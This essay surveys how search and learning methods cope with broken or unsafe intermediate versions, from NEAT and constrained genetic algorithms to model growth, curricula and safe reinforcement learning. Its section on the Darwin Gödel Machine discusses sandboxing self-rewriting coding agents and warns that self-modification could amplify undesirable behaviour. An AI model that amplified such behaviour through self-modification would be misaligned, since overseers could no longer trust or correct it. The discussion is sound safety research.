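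Suppose a program makes 1,000 changes to a robot's software, and each has a 1% chance of breaking it. If the program tests only at the end, the robot will almost certainly not work. If it tests after every ten changes and goes back to the last working version whenever a test fails, each batch has about a 90% chance of passing. Even testing after every 100 changes would avoid nearly all of the wasted work, so the designer does not need to make every intermediate version work.

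Modules make such tests possible before the whole agent is ready. An engineer can test a balance controller without the camera software if the two hardly affect each other. Simon called a system nearly decomposable when its parts interact strongly within each subsystem but only weakly between subsystems. Parts that interact strongly need to be in the same module. In the earlier example of long legs and heavy motors, an engineer who put legs and motors in separate modules, and accepted only changes that improved a module on its own, would reject both changes. Testing modules separately can also miss faults that appear only when they run together.

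Simon also described a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when turned to its correct setting, the thief needs about 500. The rewards for simple logic functions in Avida had a similar effect.

### Designs that break a rule

Suppose a robot may weigh at most 10 kg. A parent weighs 9.9 kg, and a mutation gives its offspring a larger battery, which raises the weight to 10.3 kg. A second mutation could lighten the frame and bring the weight down to 9.8 kg, producing a better robot within the limit. If the search discards every robot over 10 kg, it removes the offspring before the second mutation can occur. The search could still reach the same design by lightening the frame first, but only if a robot with the light frame and the small battery does well enough to survive.

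The best designs often lie close to such a limit, because more weight, speed or power is useful until the rule forbids it. Many mutants of a parent near the limit will break the rule. In this example, if mutations change the weight by up to 0.5 kg in either direction, with all changes equally likely, 40% of the parent's offspring are too heavy. Discarding them all slows the search most near the limit, where the best designs often are. If forbidden designs separate the permitted ones into groups, discarding may also leave the search stuck in the group where it started.

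A common alternative to discarding rule-breaking designs is to penalise them. The search then ranks a design x by Z(x) − P(x), where Z is its score and P grows with the size of the violation. Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues (2008), in *On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization*, point out that nobody has a general way to calculate the right penalty. A very large penalty has the same effect as discarding, and a very small one fills the population with high-scoring designs that break the rule. A designer faces the same difficulty when deciding how much a robot's reward should penalise falls.

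The search could also repair the offspring, for instance by thinning the frame until the robot weighs 10 kg. Thinning the frame might make it flex, and using a smaller battery instead would shorten the robot's range. *Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search* notes that a repair procedure is not always easy to define and that results depend heavily on which one is chosen.

Kimbrough and colleagues keep the rule-breaking designs in a pool of their own:

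1. The program tests every design against the rules and puts it in the permitted pool or the rule-breaking pool.
2. In the permitted pool, it selects parents by their score.
3. In the rule-breaking pool, it selects parents by how little they break the rules and ignores their score.
4. Parents produce offspring only within their own pool, but the program tests each offspring and moves it to the pool where it belongs.

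Selection moves the rule-breaking designs closer to meeting the rules, and some of their offspring do meet them. These offspring tend to differ from the designs already in the permitted pool because their ancestors were selected by a different standard.

The researchers followed one run on a standard mathematical problem with three continuous variables, four yes-or-no variables and nine constraints. Each pool held 50 designs. After 5,000 generations, the run matched the best published value, 4.5796 (lower is better), to four decimal places. In the intervals they sampled, the rule-breaking pool supplied about three offspring per generation that met the constraints, even near the end.

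The correct combination of the four yes-or-no variables first appeared in the permitted pool in generation 20 and then disappeared. It appeared in the rule-breaking pool in generation 26 and was there in most later generations. If the program had discarded all rule-breaking designs, it would have had to find the combination again among permitted ones. One run isn't enough to tell how often this happens, though Kimbrough and colleagues report that the method also beat standard ways of handling constraints in earlier tests.

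At generation 236, the pool of rule-breaking designs contained one that exceeded a single limit by 5% and had a value of 4.470, better than that of the best permitted design. An engineer could use such a design to judge what a higher weight limit would be worth.

The second pool roughly doubles the number of designs to test per generation. If the best design lies well inside the limits, much of that extra work may be wasted. Kimbrough and colleagues also suggest that discarding designs that break the limits might do better when some fairly good designs lie near the limit and the best lies far from it, because the second pool could draw the search toward the fairly good ones. But if no permitted design is known at the start, discarding leaves the search with no designs to build on. In one case they cite, the two-pool method found its first permitted design only after more than 2,500 generations.

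### Species that protect new structure

A design that follows every rule may still score badly because it is new. When a mutation adds a unit or connection to a neural network, the network usually performs worse until further mutations adjust the weights, and selection tends to remove it before that happens. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002), in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, addressed this with NEAT, a method in which networks compete mainly with others of similar structure.

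NEAT starts with networks that have no hidden units, so every input connects directly to an output. Each new connection gets a serial number, which its descendants inherit. By comparing these numbers, the program can tell which connections two networks share. It then calculates a distance between them:

distance = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W.

E is the number of connections that only one of the two networks has and that are newer than any connection in the other. D is the number of remaining connections that only one network has. N is the number of connections in the larger network, though it can be set to 1 for small networks, and W is the average difference in weight between the connections that both networks have. Two networks belong to the same species if the distance between them is below a threshold.

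NEAT divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species. Each species then receives offspring in proportion to the sum of these adjusted values, which equals its average fitness. Suppose 145 networks have an average fitness of 10, and five networks in a new species have an average fitness of 6. The five new networks would get about three of the next 150 offspring under ordinary selection in proportion to fitness, and 56 under NEAT.

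NEAT protects a species only temporarily. If the species' best fitness does not improve for 15 generations, NEAT no longer lets its members reproduce. NEAT also adds units in a way that changes the network's output only slightly. It splits an existing connection, gives the incoming half a weight of 1 and gives the outgoing half the old weight.

Stanley and Miikkulainen tested the parts of NEAT on a simulated cart that had to keep two poles upright. A run failed if it found no solution in 1,000 generations.

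| Version | Networks tested per solution, on average | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |
| Random starting networks, with species | 23,033 | 5% |
| Random starting networks, without species | 25,600 | 25% |

The difference between the first and last rows cannot all be credited to species, because the two versions also started differently. Stanley and Miikkulainen argued that without species no new structure would survive, so they had to give the last version a variety of structures from the start. The fair comparison is between the last two rows. Their averages are close, and their failure rates correspond to one and five runs out of 20, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment shows that starting small and growing was valuable on this task. Stanley and Miikkulainen say this depends on protecting new structure, but they give no figures for a version that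 started small without species.

### An archive of agents that rewrite themselves

The Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs would rule out bad intermediate versions, but they are out of reach for practical systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test. Bad versions therefore do arise, but an archive lets the search continue despite them.

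The agents in this system are programs that write software. Each consists of a fixed language model and some Python code that determines its tools and working methods. A run starts with one agent and repeats the following steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be chosen, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
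3. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

The discarded agents are equivalent to lethal mutants, because an agent that cannot edit code cannot produce another version. A low score alone does not exclude an agent.

Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements also carried over to another language model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the search, the original agent solved 19.0% of a 200-task sample of SWE-bench and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

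The line of descent to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. Both had descendants that beat every earlier agent. A rule that accepted only improvements would have ended this line, much as banning harmful mutations held back the programs in Avida. Some of the drops may be noise, however, because an agent with a true success rate of 40% will typically score about six percentage points above or below that on 60 tasks.

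Noise also inflates the winner's score, because the highest of many scores tends to be a lucky one. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without an archive, which always modified the latest agent that could still edit code. It did worse on both benchmarks because one bad change made later improvements harder. This supports keeping old agents, but the search without an archive had to build on every bad change that left the agent able to edit code. A stricter test would compare the archive with a search that always returns to its best agent so far. Searching with the archive is also slow and expensive. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and incurred high language model fees.

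Later systems change how the archive is used or what the agents can modify. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a measure for a whole clade (an agent and its descendants). An agent that scores poorly itself could still be a good parent if its descendants do well.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that generates instructions for improvement, and the agents cannot change it. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents change this procedure too. A bad change could spoil every later modification made with the procedure, so older branches that still have a working one become more valuable. The experiments again include a version without an archive.

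### Keeping a weak variant without letting it act

A bad controller stored in an archive can do harm only when someone runs it, and the methods above differ in how much they need to run candidate designs. Kimbrough and colleagues could check their constraints by arithmetic. The networks in NEAT had to control a cart, but the cart and its poles were simulated.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an archived agent has to run whenever the system selects it as a parent, because it writes the code of its offspring. Zhang and colleagues ran all the agents in isolated sandboxes with time limits and restricted network access. They also monitored changes to the code and did not use the agents for real software work. They report no evidence of harmful behaviour.

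To enter the archive, an agent must run and be able to edit code, but this requirement does not test whether it is safe. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, self-modification could amplify undesirable behaviour over generations. Old scores can also become unreliable when the tasks or the language model changes.

A designer can therefore set one standard for choosing parents and a much stricter one for deployment. For example, an archive might hold 1,000 walking controllers, including many that fall over in a simulator. The designer would put a controller on the real robot only if it stayed upright on a wide range of simulated floors, but controllers that failed this test could still be used as parents.

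Testing variants in a simulator or sandbox is only as reliable as the simulator or sandbox itself. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, a robot's controller may pass every test and the robot may still fall on the real floor. Without a simulator, the designer has to exclude variants that might do irreparable damage before running them, even though some might have led to better designs.

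## Growing and training an agent in stages

A designer can try to keep the agent working at every stage, rather than help a search get past broken variants. The agent starts with a small network, an easily controlled body or a protected environment, and moves to the next stage only when it can handle the current one. Much of the remaining risk then comes from the transitions between stages.

### Enlarging a network without changing its output

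A network that is too small for its task has to grow, but adding units with random weights disturbs what it has already learned. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) gives a rule that avoids this. To widen a layer, the program copies a hidden unit and its incoming weights. It then halves the outgoing weights of both the original and the copy or, if there are k identical units, divides the original outgoing weights by k.

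Suppose a robot's balance controller receives its tilt x₁ and tilt speed x₂. It has two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), and sends the motor the command y = 3h₁ + 4h₂. For x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, both units output 3, so y = 21. After the program copies h₂ into a new unit h₃, the command is

y = 3h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃ = 9 + 6 + 6 = 21.

The two networks agree for every input because h₃ always equals h₂. Without the halving, the command would have jumped to 33, and the robot might have overcorrected and fallen.

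Training would change a unit and its exact copy in the same way, so the copy would add nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little noise to the copy's weights, unless randomness in the training method already makes the two units diverge. With the noise, the larger network matches the old one only approximately.

To make a network deeper, the program inserts a layer that passes its input through unchanged. This works for units that replace negative values with zero, since doing so twice has the same effect as doing it once. It does not work for some other common units, such as the logistic sigmoid.

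Chen and colleagues tested widening on an image classifier. They trained a narrow version, with about 30% of the usual weights in most of the narrowed layers, and then widened it to full size. It learned faster than a network widened with random units and reached the same final accuracy as one trained from scratch. But the rule protects the network only at the moment of growth, so a later training step can still damage it.

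### Growing large language models

*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) still uses Net2Net as its baseline for widening. *SCALE* (2025) widens language models so that they can learn new material without losing the old. Some of the weights it adds can start at any value, because the original outputs do not depend on them.

Preserving a model's function exactly during growth seems to matter more for its performance immediately afterward than for its final performance. Wang, Ding and colleagues (*Beyond Sunk Costs*, 2025) enlarged mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Doubling both the number of experts and the number used at once left the output unchanged except for a little noise added deliberately. Doubling the number of layers changed the output and tended to reduce accuracy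 more at first, but the deeper models generally did better after further training.

The initial loss was small even for the deeper models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the structure of modern language models, in which each layer adds a correction to a signal that otherwise passes straight through. They expect much more damage in older designs such as BERT, which rescale the signal after each addition.

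The order of the copied layers also matters. A three-layer network can grow to six by stacking (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3) or by copying each layer in place (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3). In a well-trained model, the typical size of the weights changes gradually from layer to layer. Stacking puts an early layer directly after the last one, which in one model created a jump in weight size about ten times the usual difference between neighboring layers. Copying in place gave better results when the small model was well trained, but the two methods did about equally well when it was less trained.

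Wang and colleagues grew a model from 17 billion parameters to 70 billion in two steps. It scored 6.18 percentage points higher on a set of tests than a large model trained from scratch with the same additional computation. That comparison leaves out the computation already spent on the 17-billion-parameter model. In smaller experiments that counted all the computation, growing a model worked about as well as training one from scratch, or slightly better, unless the growth came so late that little training remained.

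*Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) argues that the benefit of reusing a model levels off if that model has been heavily trained. Growth is also not always necessary. *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026) notes that a model of fixed size can learn new material with limited forgetting if training replays some of the old data.

A bad transition can be hard to notice. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes growing a language model in stages to about 120 billion parameters. In one failed conversion, the software copied weights from the old model to the new one by name. Where the names differed, it left the new weights random and still reported success. The resulting model had the right size and could go on training. Shravan's remedy was to trace every weight in the new model to its source in the old one and refuse to load the model if any weight was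 missing.

In another step, Shravan turned 20 experts into 460 by making 23 altered copies of each. When the copies are nearly identical, the router tends to use only one copy of each expert, so most of the added capacity goes unused. Making the router's choices partly random early on gives the copies time to become different.

The timing of a change also matters, because updates in the final phase of training become too small to repair much damage. Shravan removed the model's main system for encoding word positions before that phase, and the loss rose by about 0.12 but soon recovered. The report covers one family of models and gives no benchmark scores, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often failures occur.

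### Bodies that change

Growing a robot's body is harder, because no simple copying rule ensures that an old command will have the same effect on longer legs. The designer can instead start with a body that is easier to control.

In *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior*, Bongard (2011) evolved controllers for simulated robots that started life with eel-like bodies and grew legs as they moved. Later in evolution, the eel-like phase gradually disappeared, until the robots had legs from the start. Populations that passed through the eel-like form evolved a gait for the legged body sooner than populations that had legs throughout, and the resulting gaits were more robust. The simulations would have taken 50 to 100 years on a single machine, according to Discover's *Robots That Evolve Like Animals Are Tough and Smart—Like Animals*.

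Bongard told New Atlas that the search could solve movement first and then deal with balance gradually. A controller that has to work in a series of bodies cannot rely on the exact details of one, and the robots whose bodies had changed also coped better with unfamiliar attempts to tip them over.

Bongard also built a four-legged Lego robot with a brace on its front and back legs. According to RobAid's *Evolutive morphological change of robots enhances their capabilities*, the brace gradually raised the robot off the ground while it moved. A robot lying flat can't fall far, so a bad controller can do less damage than when the robot is standing.

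Changing a robot's body during its life does not always help. *Environmental Regulation Using Plasticoding for the Evolution of Robots* describes two later studies of this kind of development, and only one found that it made evolution easier. In *How morphological development can guide evolution* (Kriegman, Cheney and Bongard, 2018), the benefit depended on finding bodies that tolerated changes in their controllers. Evolution then fixed those bodies genetically, while the controllers continued to change.

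*Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines* (2017) reduces the selection pressure on robots whose bodies have recently changed, much as NEAT protects networks with new structure. The protected robots tended to become significantly fitter than their predecessors with the old body. However, the search keeps testing some poorly coordinated robots, which could mean more falls on real hardware.

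### Learning within a lifetime

An agent that can learn may make up for gaps in its inherited design. Selection can then favour a design that is nearly right, even if it would be useless without learning. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, showed this with an extreme case. Their simulated organisms had a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible arrangements of these connections was any use. All the other arrangements scored the same.

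Each connection had its own gene, which could be correct, wrong or learnable. A learnable gene made the connection a switch, and the organism tried random settings of all its switches until it found the useful arrangement. An organism with even one wrong gene could never succeed. Offspring inherited the genes but not the learned settings.

Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, give the model's details. Each of 1,000 organisms had up to 1,000 trials. An organism that succeeded on trial g had fitness

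1 + 19(1 − g/1,000),

and one that never succeeded had fitness 1. An organism born with all 20 genes correct had fitness 20.

Consider an organism with ten correct genes and ten learnable ones. Each trial has a 1 in 1,024 chance of setting all ten switches correctly, so the chance of success within 1,000 trials is

1 − (1,023/1,024)^1,000 ≈ 62%.

If one more gene is correct, only nine switches remain, and the chance of success rises to 86%. The table shows the same calculation for other organisms with no wrong genes.

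| Learnable genes (the rest correct) | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 12 | 22% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 9 | 86% | 11.7 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | already correct | 20 |

Without learning, every organism except one with all the correct genes would have a fitness of 1, so selection would not favor an organism with 19 correct genes over one with none. With learning, each additional correct gene shortens the search and raises average fitness. When evolution gradually makes a learned trait innate, biologists call it the Baldwin effect. *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* reports a strong form of this effect in simulated robots with evolving bodies.

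The fitness slope is steeper in some places than in others. If a quarter of all genes are wrong, about three organisms in a starting population of 1,000 have no wrong genes, and only those three can benefit from learning. Near the top of the slope, replacing the last five learnable genes with correct innate ones raises fitness by just 3%, so selection only weakly favors this change.

Fontanari and Santos note that the 1987 simulation showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. They ran the model until every organism had the same genes. The perfect design took over in 16.7% of runs with learning, compared with an estimated one in ten million without it. They also found that about 256 trials per life would have given better odds than 1,000, because when learning is easy, being born with the perfect design gives little advantage. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning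 in Neural Networks*, likewise found that evolution was fastest with an intermediate amount of learning.

In the model, a failed trial lowers an organism's fitness but does no other harm. A generation of 1,000 robots with 1,000 trials each would run up to a million trials, and a robot with ten learnable settings would fail about 1,023 times on average before it succeeded. If each failure were a fall, the designer would need a simulator or some way to catch the robot.

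### A teacher that decides when to remove protection

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) compares safe training to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels and later with only knee guards. In its method, a teacher program oversees the learner, called the student, using a fixed set of interventions. Each intervention has a list of trigger states and a rule that, when the student enters one of those states, moves it to a safe state. The teacher does not need to know how to do the student's task, but somebody has to supply interventions that work.

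The teacher looks for a good order of interventions by training a series of students:

1. A new student starts to learn under the first intervention in the teacher's current plan.
2. At regular points, the teacher measures the student's return and how often it needs rescuing. If the return is high enough and rescues are rare enough, the teacher switches to the next intervention.
3. When training ends, the teacher measures the student's return in the original environment, without interventions.
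4. An optimisation program uses the results to adjust the order of interventions and the thresholds for switching, and the teacher tries the new plan on another student.

The student is safe during training if every unsafe state is a trigger state, in which the teacher intervenes, and no single action can take the student from a non-trigger state into an unsafe one. For example, a robot that moves at most 20 cm per step cannot reach the edge of a staircase if the teacher always rescues it once it comes within half a metre.

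Safety after training requires a further condition. Let κ be the number of failures per episode that the designer will accept on average. During training, the student must keep its average failures below κᵢ and its average rescues below τᵢ. If

κᵢ + τᵢ ≤ κ,

a student that meets both limits will also be acceptable without the teacher, even if every rescue would have been a failure. The condition says nothing about a student that has not yet learned to meet the limits.

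In a grid world with dangerous lakes, one of the teacher's interventions moved the student back to where it had been one step earlier. Students trained with it learned to reach the goal, but their performance levelled off because they could recover from mistakes that would have been final without the teacher. Another intervention sent students back to the start, and those trained only with it did not explore enough to reach the goal. The best plan, found after training 30 students, used the one-step reset first and the return to the start later.

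Turchetta and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated Moon lander, using a narrow and a wide funnel-shaped boundary above the landing pad. The narrow boundary made learning easier but kept students away from many situations. The optimised plan started with the narrow boundary and then switched to the wide one. The researchers trained ten students with each plan.

| Training method | Failures per student during training | Failure rate afterwards, without a teacher |
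|---|---|---|
| Narrow boundary only | 1.0 | 30.0% |
| Wide boundary only | 3.4 | 17.6% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 10.5% |
| No teacher | 1,228.8 | 7.9% |

The optimised plan removed nearly all the failures in training with little apparent loss in final performance. If the two failure rates are accurate, a student trained without a teacher would need about 47,000 landings before its lower rate made up for its failures in training. The small difference between the rates may be due to chance. For students with noisy sensors, the same plan gave a final failure rate of 10.5%, compared with 11.8% without the teacher.

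But a student with a 10.5% failure rate will fail as often in its first 15 landings as it did in all of its training. The narrow boundary led to the fewest failures during training and the most afterwards, so having few failures under protection does not show that a student is ready to lose it. Searching for a good plan also risks failures, because the teacher tests each student without protection at the end. Turchetta and colleagues suggest training the teacher in a simulator and then using its plan for physical robots.

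*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) adjusts a safety budget while a single agent learns, so it does not need earlier students. But it does not reset the agent after a violation, so it would be a poor choice where one violation could wreck the robot.

### From a simulator to the real machine

A simulator protects the robot more than a teacher with resets does, because a simulated robot can fall a million times without damage. The designer trains and tests the policy in the simulator, then copies it to the real robot. If the simulator differs from the real world, the robot is in danger again on its first real step, because it has no experience of the difference and nothing resets it after a fall.

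Training can worsen the effects of a difference between the simulator and the real world. Suppose a robot's foot slips when the ratio of its sideways force to its downward force exceeds the friction coefficient, which is 0.8 in the simulator and 0.5 on the real floor. A robot rewarded for speed may learn to push with a ratio of 0.7. It will never slip in the simulator, but it will slip on the real floor whenever it pushes that hard. A slower gait with a ratio of 0.4 would be safe on both floors, but the robot would not learn it because it earns less reward.

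Engineers often deal with differences between the simulator and the real world by varying the simulator during training, a method called domain randomisation. If the friction coefficient ranges from 0.4 to 1.0 and the robot cannot tell which floor it is on, it has to keep the ratio of horizontal to vertical force against the floor below 0.4 to avoid slipping. This gives up at least 43% of the acceleration that a ratio of 0.7 would allow. Randomisation also protects the robot only against differences that the designer thought to include, so varying the friction does not prepare it for a motor that responds late.

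More simulated trials do not remove the risk of simulator error either. Suppose the designer sees a 10% chance that an error in the simulator would make the robot fall on every real floor. The first real trial then carries a risk of at least 10%, whether the policy has passed a thousand simulated trials or a million. Only evidence from the real world, such as measurements of the floor and motors or trials with some protection, can reduce that part of the risk.

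The designer can therefore make the move in stages, for example by hanging the robot from a loose safety harness and limiting its speed. Even after thirty harnessed walks without a fall, the true fall rate could still be nearly 10%. The harness has to stay slack, because a robot that learns to lean on it will face another transfer gap when someone takes it off.

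## Learning by trial and error under a limit on expected harm

A robot often keeps learning after it leaves its simulator or harness, which requires trying actions with unknown results. A designer can set a limit on the average harm from these trials. The usual methods turn the limit into a penalty on harm, but the learner often has to exceed the limit before the penalty is high enough to enforce it.

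### Why plain exploration keeps causing accidents

A standard teaching example has an agent cross a grid, moving one square at a time in four directions. The shortest route to the goal takes ten steps beside a cliff. Suppose the agent uses the ε-greedy method with ε = 0.1, so that 10% of its moves are random. A quarter of the random moves beside the cliff go over the edge, which makes the risk 2.5% per step. The chance of a fall in an episode is

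1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%.

The agent runs this risk even when it knows the route perfectly, and in 1,000 episodes it would fall about 224 times. To cut the risk to 1% per episode, the designer would have to make only about one move in 250 random, which would slow exploration everywhere else on the grid. The agent could instead walk one row further from the edge. It would then fall only after two consecutive random moves towards the cliff, which would lower the risk to about 0.6% but add two steps to the route.

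To choose the safer row, the agent first has to learn that the edge is dangerous. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each move it shifts this estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state and the maximum is over the actions available there. A penalty of −100 for falling enters the calculation only after a fall. If all estimates start at zero and each ordinary step has a reward of −1, an untried step over the edge even looks better than the steps the agent has already tried. A larger penalty makes the lesson stronger, but it does not prevent the first fall.

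A neural network can generalize from one fall to similar squares, but it can also forget what it learned. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem in deep Q-networks, which estimate Q with a neural network and usually train it on a store of recent experience. Once the agent has learned to avoid accidents, newer experience replaces the old accidents in the store. Further training can then change the network's estimates for dangerous states, and the store no longer has examples to correct them. Storing all past experience doesn't solve the problem, because accidents become an ever smaller share of the data.

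Lipton and colleagues built a very simple task in which a player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player left or right by 0.01, plus a random disturbance of similar size. The reward equals the position, so it is highest near the right edge, but a player who goes past 1 falls off. The network controlling the player soon learned to turn back in time. After more training, it moved right from every position, and the player fell again. In another simple task, balancing a pole on a cart, the network settled into a constant rate of accidents.

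Their remedy, which they call intrinsic fear, is a second network that estimates the chance of an accident within the next few steps. After every accident, the software puts the last few states before it into a permanent store of dangerous states. The second network trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, however rare accidents have become. If F(s′) is its estimate and λ a fixed weight, the agent shifts Q(s, a) towards

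r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′).

On the hill, every agent with this addition stopped falling within 14 episodes. Simply replaying old accidents more often did not help. The warning also has to come early enough. On the cart, some agents trained with a short warning period kept having accidents because their second network warned them only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. In the video game Seaquest, the addition raised the score but left the accident rate about the same.

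The penalty can also make the agent avoid good states near dangerous ones. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting loss of reward, assuming that the second network is accurate and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the best policy has at most a 0.1% chance of being in a dangerous state and λ is 40, as it was on the hill, the average reward falls by at most 0.04. If the chance is 5%, the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing because the average reward cannot fall by more than 1. The method also needs real accidents to learn from, so it can stop an agent from repeating a mistake but is of little use if the first mistake destroys the robot.

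### Keeping a way back

Some methods try to prevent the first irreversible mistake by restricting where the agent may explore. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) considers whether an agent, such as a planetary rover, could return to its starting point if recalled at a random moment. The rover may follow an exploration policy only if some return policy would then bring it back with at least a chosen probability, such as 98%, calculated from its current beliefs about the terrain.

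Moldovan and Abbeel show that simpler rules fail. A list of safe places is not enough, because risk depends on what the rover does there and how often. For example, a single trip along a crumbling ledge may be acceptable even if a hundred trips are not. Knowing that a way back exists is not enough either, because the rover may not know which way it is. If the way out of a valley is equally likely to be to the north or to the west, and a wrong turn is fatal, the rover has only a 50% chance of returning.

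Planning with an average of the possible worlds is also a mistake. Suppose a gate is equally likely to be always open or permanently jammed. In the average world, it opens on half of all attempts, so a rover that keeps trying will eventually get through. In reality, the rover has a 50% chance of being stuck behind it.

Even deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore calculate a lower bound on the chance of return and require the bound to meet the chosen level. This protects the rover but rules out some safe policies. In one small example, their method overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two.

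They tested it on a simulated rover, using height data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it could not leave. It explored for 15,000 steps under each requirement. The information gained is the reduction in uncertainty (entropy) of its height map.

| Required chance of return | Information gained | Planning time per step |
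|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the restricted rovers, those with stricter requirements explored less. The rover that had to keep a 98% chance of return gained about a fifth as much information as the one that needed only 70%. A requirement of 100% made exploration impossible. These figures come from a single map, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere.

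An agent that can return to safety may still be damaged along the way. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore combines the return requirement with a rule that each step must be safe. Its agent uses a statistical model to predict how safe unvisited places are and to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. On a smaller piece of Martian terrain, the agent covered more than 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version without the return requirement soon reached a point with no safe path onward, and a version that considered only whether it could return behaved unsafely.

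### Turning a limit into a price

The rover needs a probability model of its surroundings, and designers rarely have one for a walking robot controlled by a large neural network. They more often measure the cost that each version of the policy incurs and require the expected total to stay below a limit. A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary decision process with this requirement added:

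maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

J(π) is again the expected total reward of policy π, and J_c(π) is its expected total cost. A designer can add further costs, each with its own limit. Kushwaha and colleagues note that linear programming, a standard method, finds the best policy if the problem is small and the designer knows the transition probabilities.

The best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose a robot has a slow gait that earns 6 per episode with 0.1 falls on average, and a fast one that earns 10 with 0.5 falls. The limit is an average of 0.2 falls per episode. Always using the fast gait would break this limit, but a robot that picks it at random in a quarter of its episodes meets the limit exactly and earns an average of 7.

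Learning programs usually handle the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price per unit of cost. The agent maximises

J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

and after each round of training the program adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d)).

Here α sets how fast the penalty rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. In a blog post quoted by VentureBeat (2019), OpenAI illustrated the idea with an agent that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine and accepts whatever collision rate results, whereas in the constrained version the designer sets the acceptable rate and the program adjusts the fine.

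This invented example shows what happens while the program is still finding the penalty per fall, λ. A robot walking at speed v receives a reward of 12v − v² per hour and falls v times per hour, and the limit is two falls per hour. In each round, the robot walks for an hour at the best speed for the current penalty, (12 − λ)/2. The program starts with λ = 0 and uses α = 1.

| Round | Price per fall, λ | Speed and falls per hour | Falls above the limit | Reward per hour |
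|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 32 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 27 |
| 4 | 7 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 23.75 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 21.9 |
| Final value | 8 | 2 | 0 | 20 |

The final policy meets the limit, but every earlier version exceeds it. The total excess approaches eight falls, which follows from the update rule. The penalty weight rises only when the robot exceeds the limit, by α for each unit of excess. If the weight starts at zero and has to reach λ*, the earlier versions must together exceed the limit by at least λ*/α.

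A larger α reduces this minimum but can cause overcorrection. With α = 3, the penalty jumps to 12 after one round and the robot stops moving. The designer could instead start with a high penalty, which protects the robot at first but discourages it from learning to walk.

In real training, the penalty weight on harm takes time to adjust, a delay that the example leaves out. A robot that can't yet walk may cause little harm, so the weight stays low until the robot learns a fast and dangerous gait. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports this delay in a simulated four-legged robot, which earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower safe area. Under the Lagrangian method, the robot roughly met the limit until about the 350th update. Then it learned to run, and its measured harm rose sharply before the penalty weight could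 catch up. In simpler tasks, a starting weight of 1,000 kept the agents within the limit but could substantially reduce their reward.

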